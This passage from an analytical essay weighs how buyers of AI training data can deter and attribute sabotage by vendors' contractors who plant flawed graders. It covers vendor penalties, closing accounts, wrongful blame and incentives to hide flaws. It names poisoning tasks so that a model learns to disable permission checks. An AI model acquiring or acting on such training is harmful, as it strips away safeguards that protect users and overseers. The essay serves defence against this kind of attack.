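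An intruder has even less to fear, because the record identifies somebody else. If he wanted to harm the vendor as well as the model, the signature would help him by putting the blame on the vendor.

### Vendors have customers to lose

A buyer might not need to deter any of these people directly. It can punish the vendor, which is easy to identify and wants future business, and leave the vendor to control its contributors. Edwards and colleagues describe a version of this in war. In 2008 a smaller armed group fired rockets from Gaza, and Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for any further attacks. Edwards and colleagues write that Hamas usually restrained the group afterwards.

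The invented delivery gives this argument some support. Losing the customer for two years costs the vendor up to $1.07 million. Suppose, as before, that blind solves cost $18,000 and cut the chance of a planted flaw from 5% to 1%, and that the buyer finds half of such flaws. The blind solves then save the vendor an expected $21,400 in lost business, so they are worth making, even though they weren't when only the capped damages were at stake.

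But on these figures, the vendor is deterred only if it is at least 84% sure the customer would leave. Recent events give it little reason to be that sure, since most of Mercor's and Irregular's customers appear to have stayed. A vendor with scarce experts can reasonably expect its customers to forgive it.

Inexpensive precautions are worthwhile despite this objection. Document and background checks for all 25 contractors cost at most about $2,600. If a planted flaw is certain to drive the customer away, the checks pay for themselves by cutting the chance of a flaw by half a percentage point. If the customer has only a one in four chance of leaving, the checks must cut the chance of a flaw by two points. So the threat of losing customers probably persuades vendors to find out who works for them, but it may not persuade them to read the graders.

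### Attackers out of reach

The argument against deterrence is that naming suppliers doesn't deter the people who could do the most harm. A state that wants to teach a developer's model to disable permission checks has money, patience and a choice of identities. In the Axios and TanStack attacks, the records pointed to the victims, and stricter attribution would have added detail to those records without making the attackers easier to arrest.

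Naming the supplier may also push attackers towards methods that leave somebody else's name behind. Nagin reports that when police concentrate on high-crime streets, crime doesn't move to the neighbouring ones in any material way, and sometimes falls there too. That is encouraging, but switching is easier for a contributor who doesn't want his name on a grader, because he can rent an account, while a mugger who gives up on one corner has to find another that suits him.

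This argument seems right about determined attackers, whom buyers fear most, but attribution can still deter others. Renting an account takes effort and leaves a witness, so a contractor acting on a passing grudge may not bother. Repeated face matches would also raise the price of renting an account, though an attacker with a large budget would pay it.

### Closing an account

Naming a contributor can be useful even if it deters no one. Nagin distinguishes deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by isolating people who would otherwise commit it. Closing a contractor's account is a form of incapacitation that costs far less than prison, and it works even against someone using a false name, until they obtain another account.

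Personal signatures speed up the search for a culprit's other flaws within one delivery, and save even more time when he has worked on several. Suppose he wrote 16 tasks in each of four deliveries, and the vendor sold each delivery to five developers. He has then written 64 of the vendor's 1,600 tasks, and 320 copies of them are in use. At an hour per task, an expert could check his 64 in eight working days. Checking all 1,600 would take 40 weeks, during which the developers might keep training on the rest of his work. The search works equally well whether the account is in his own name, a cousin's or a stolen one, as long as the same person kept using it.

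The buyer needs little evidence to set aside a contributor's tasks, but should need far more to accuse him. Setting aside one contributor's 16 tasks wastes $16,000. If a planted flaw would ruin $960,000 worth of compute, doing so is worthwhile whenever the chance that he planted one is above one in 60.

### Blaming the wrong person

A buyer needs stronger evidence to accuse a contractor of sabotage than to set his tasks aside. Suppose vendors make 100 deliveries with 25 contractors each, and one of the 2,500 contractors is a saboteur who altered 8 of his 16 tasks. Suppose also that one contractor in 50 is careless and gets 40% of his graders wrong on average. About 14 of the 50 careless contractors would also have at least 8 flawed tasks. A buyer that treated 8 flaws as proof of sabotage would accuse about 15 people and be wrong about 14 of them. But a one in 15 chance of sabotage is enough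 to justify setting a contractor's tasks aside.

Signatures can make a wrong accusation more convincing. In 1998, while the American Defense Department was preparing for possible action against Iraq, it found that somebody was breaking into military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that the department first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. Iraq was a plausible suspect and the technical trail seemed to fit, but the attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

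An attacker can also choose whom to frame. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to attackers who imitate others, and find that they prefer to imitate those who already look aggressive, who are easy to imitate, and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. An intruder who had stolen several contractors' logins would therefore have reason to use the one belonging to a contractor with a poor record and a long list of personal signatures, because the evidence would match what investigators expected.

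A contractor who is blamed has few ways to defend herself. She may be working alone in another country, with no contract with the buyer and no access to the files. If vendors share a list of banned contributors, one vendor's mistake would count against her at the others. Before banning her, the vendor could show her the evidence, let her point out log entries she doesn't recognise, and have someone who didn't review her tasks decide. It should not give her name to other vendors until that is done. These steps do little harm because the suspicious tasks are already out of training.

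### Reasons to keep quiet

Heavy penalties also discourage vendors from reporting their own flaws. Suppose a vendor discovers a bad grader after delivery, and the buyer has a 50% chance of finding it. If the vendor would lose the customer whether it reports the flaw or the buyer finds it, reporting costs it $1.07 million for certain, while hiding the flaw costs $535,000 on average. The prospect of repeat business is therefore a vendor's best reason to prevent flaws, but also a strong reason to hide them.

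The buyer can fix this by writing into the contract that a flaw the vendor reports first carries less than half the usual penalty. The promise has to come in advance because leniency offered after the vendor has confessed does little to encourage confession. The buyer might even charge nothing for honest mistakes. Contractors should be treated the same way. Somebody who realises a week later that her grader accepts wrong answers should be able to say so without losing the job, or she will keep quiet and hope that nobody notices.

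A buyer may have its own reasons for silence. In Edwards and colleagues' game, a victim who isn't sure whether blame will hurt the attacker should accuse only if its confidence is above this threshold:

```
(cost of a failed accusation − cost of silence)
÷ (gain from a successful accusation + cost of a failed one)
```

Suppose an accusation the vendor could dismiss would cost the buyer $300,000 in delays and lost supplies, silence would cost $100,000, and a successful accusation would bring in $100,000. If the chance of success is below 50%, the buyer does better to drop the graders and say nothing, especially if an announcement would also tell its customers that its model may have learned to disable permission checks. Other developers that bought the same tasks would then keep training on them, unless the contract required the buyer to tell the vendor and the vendor to warn them.
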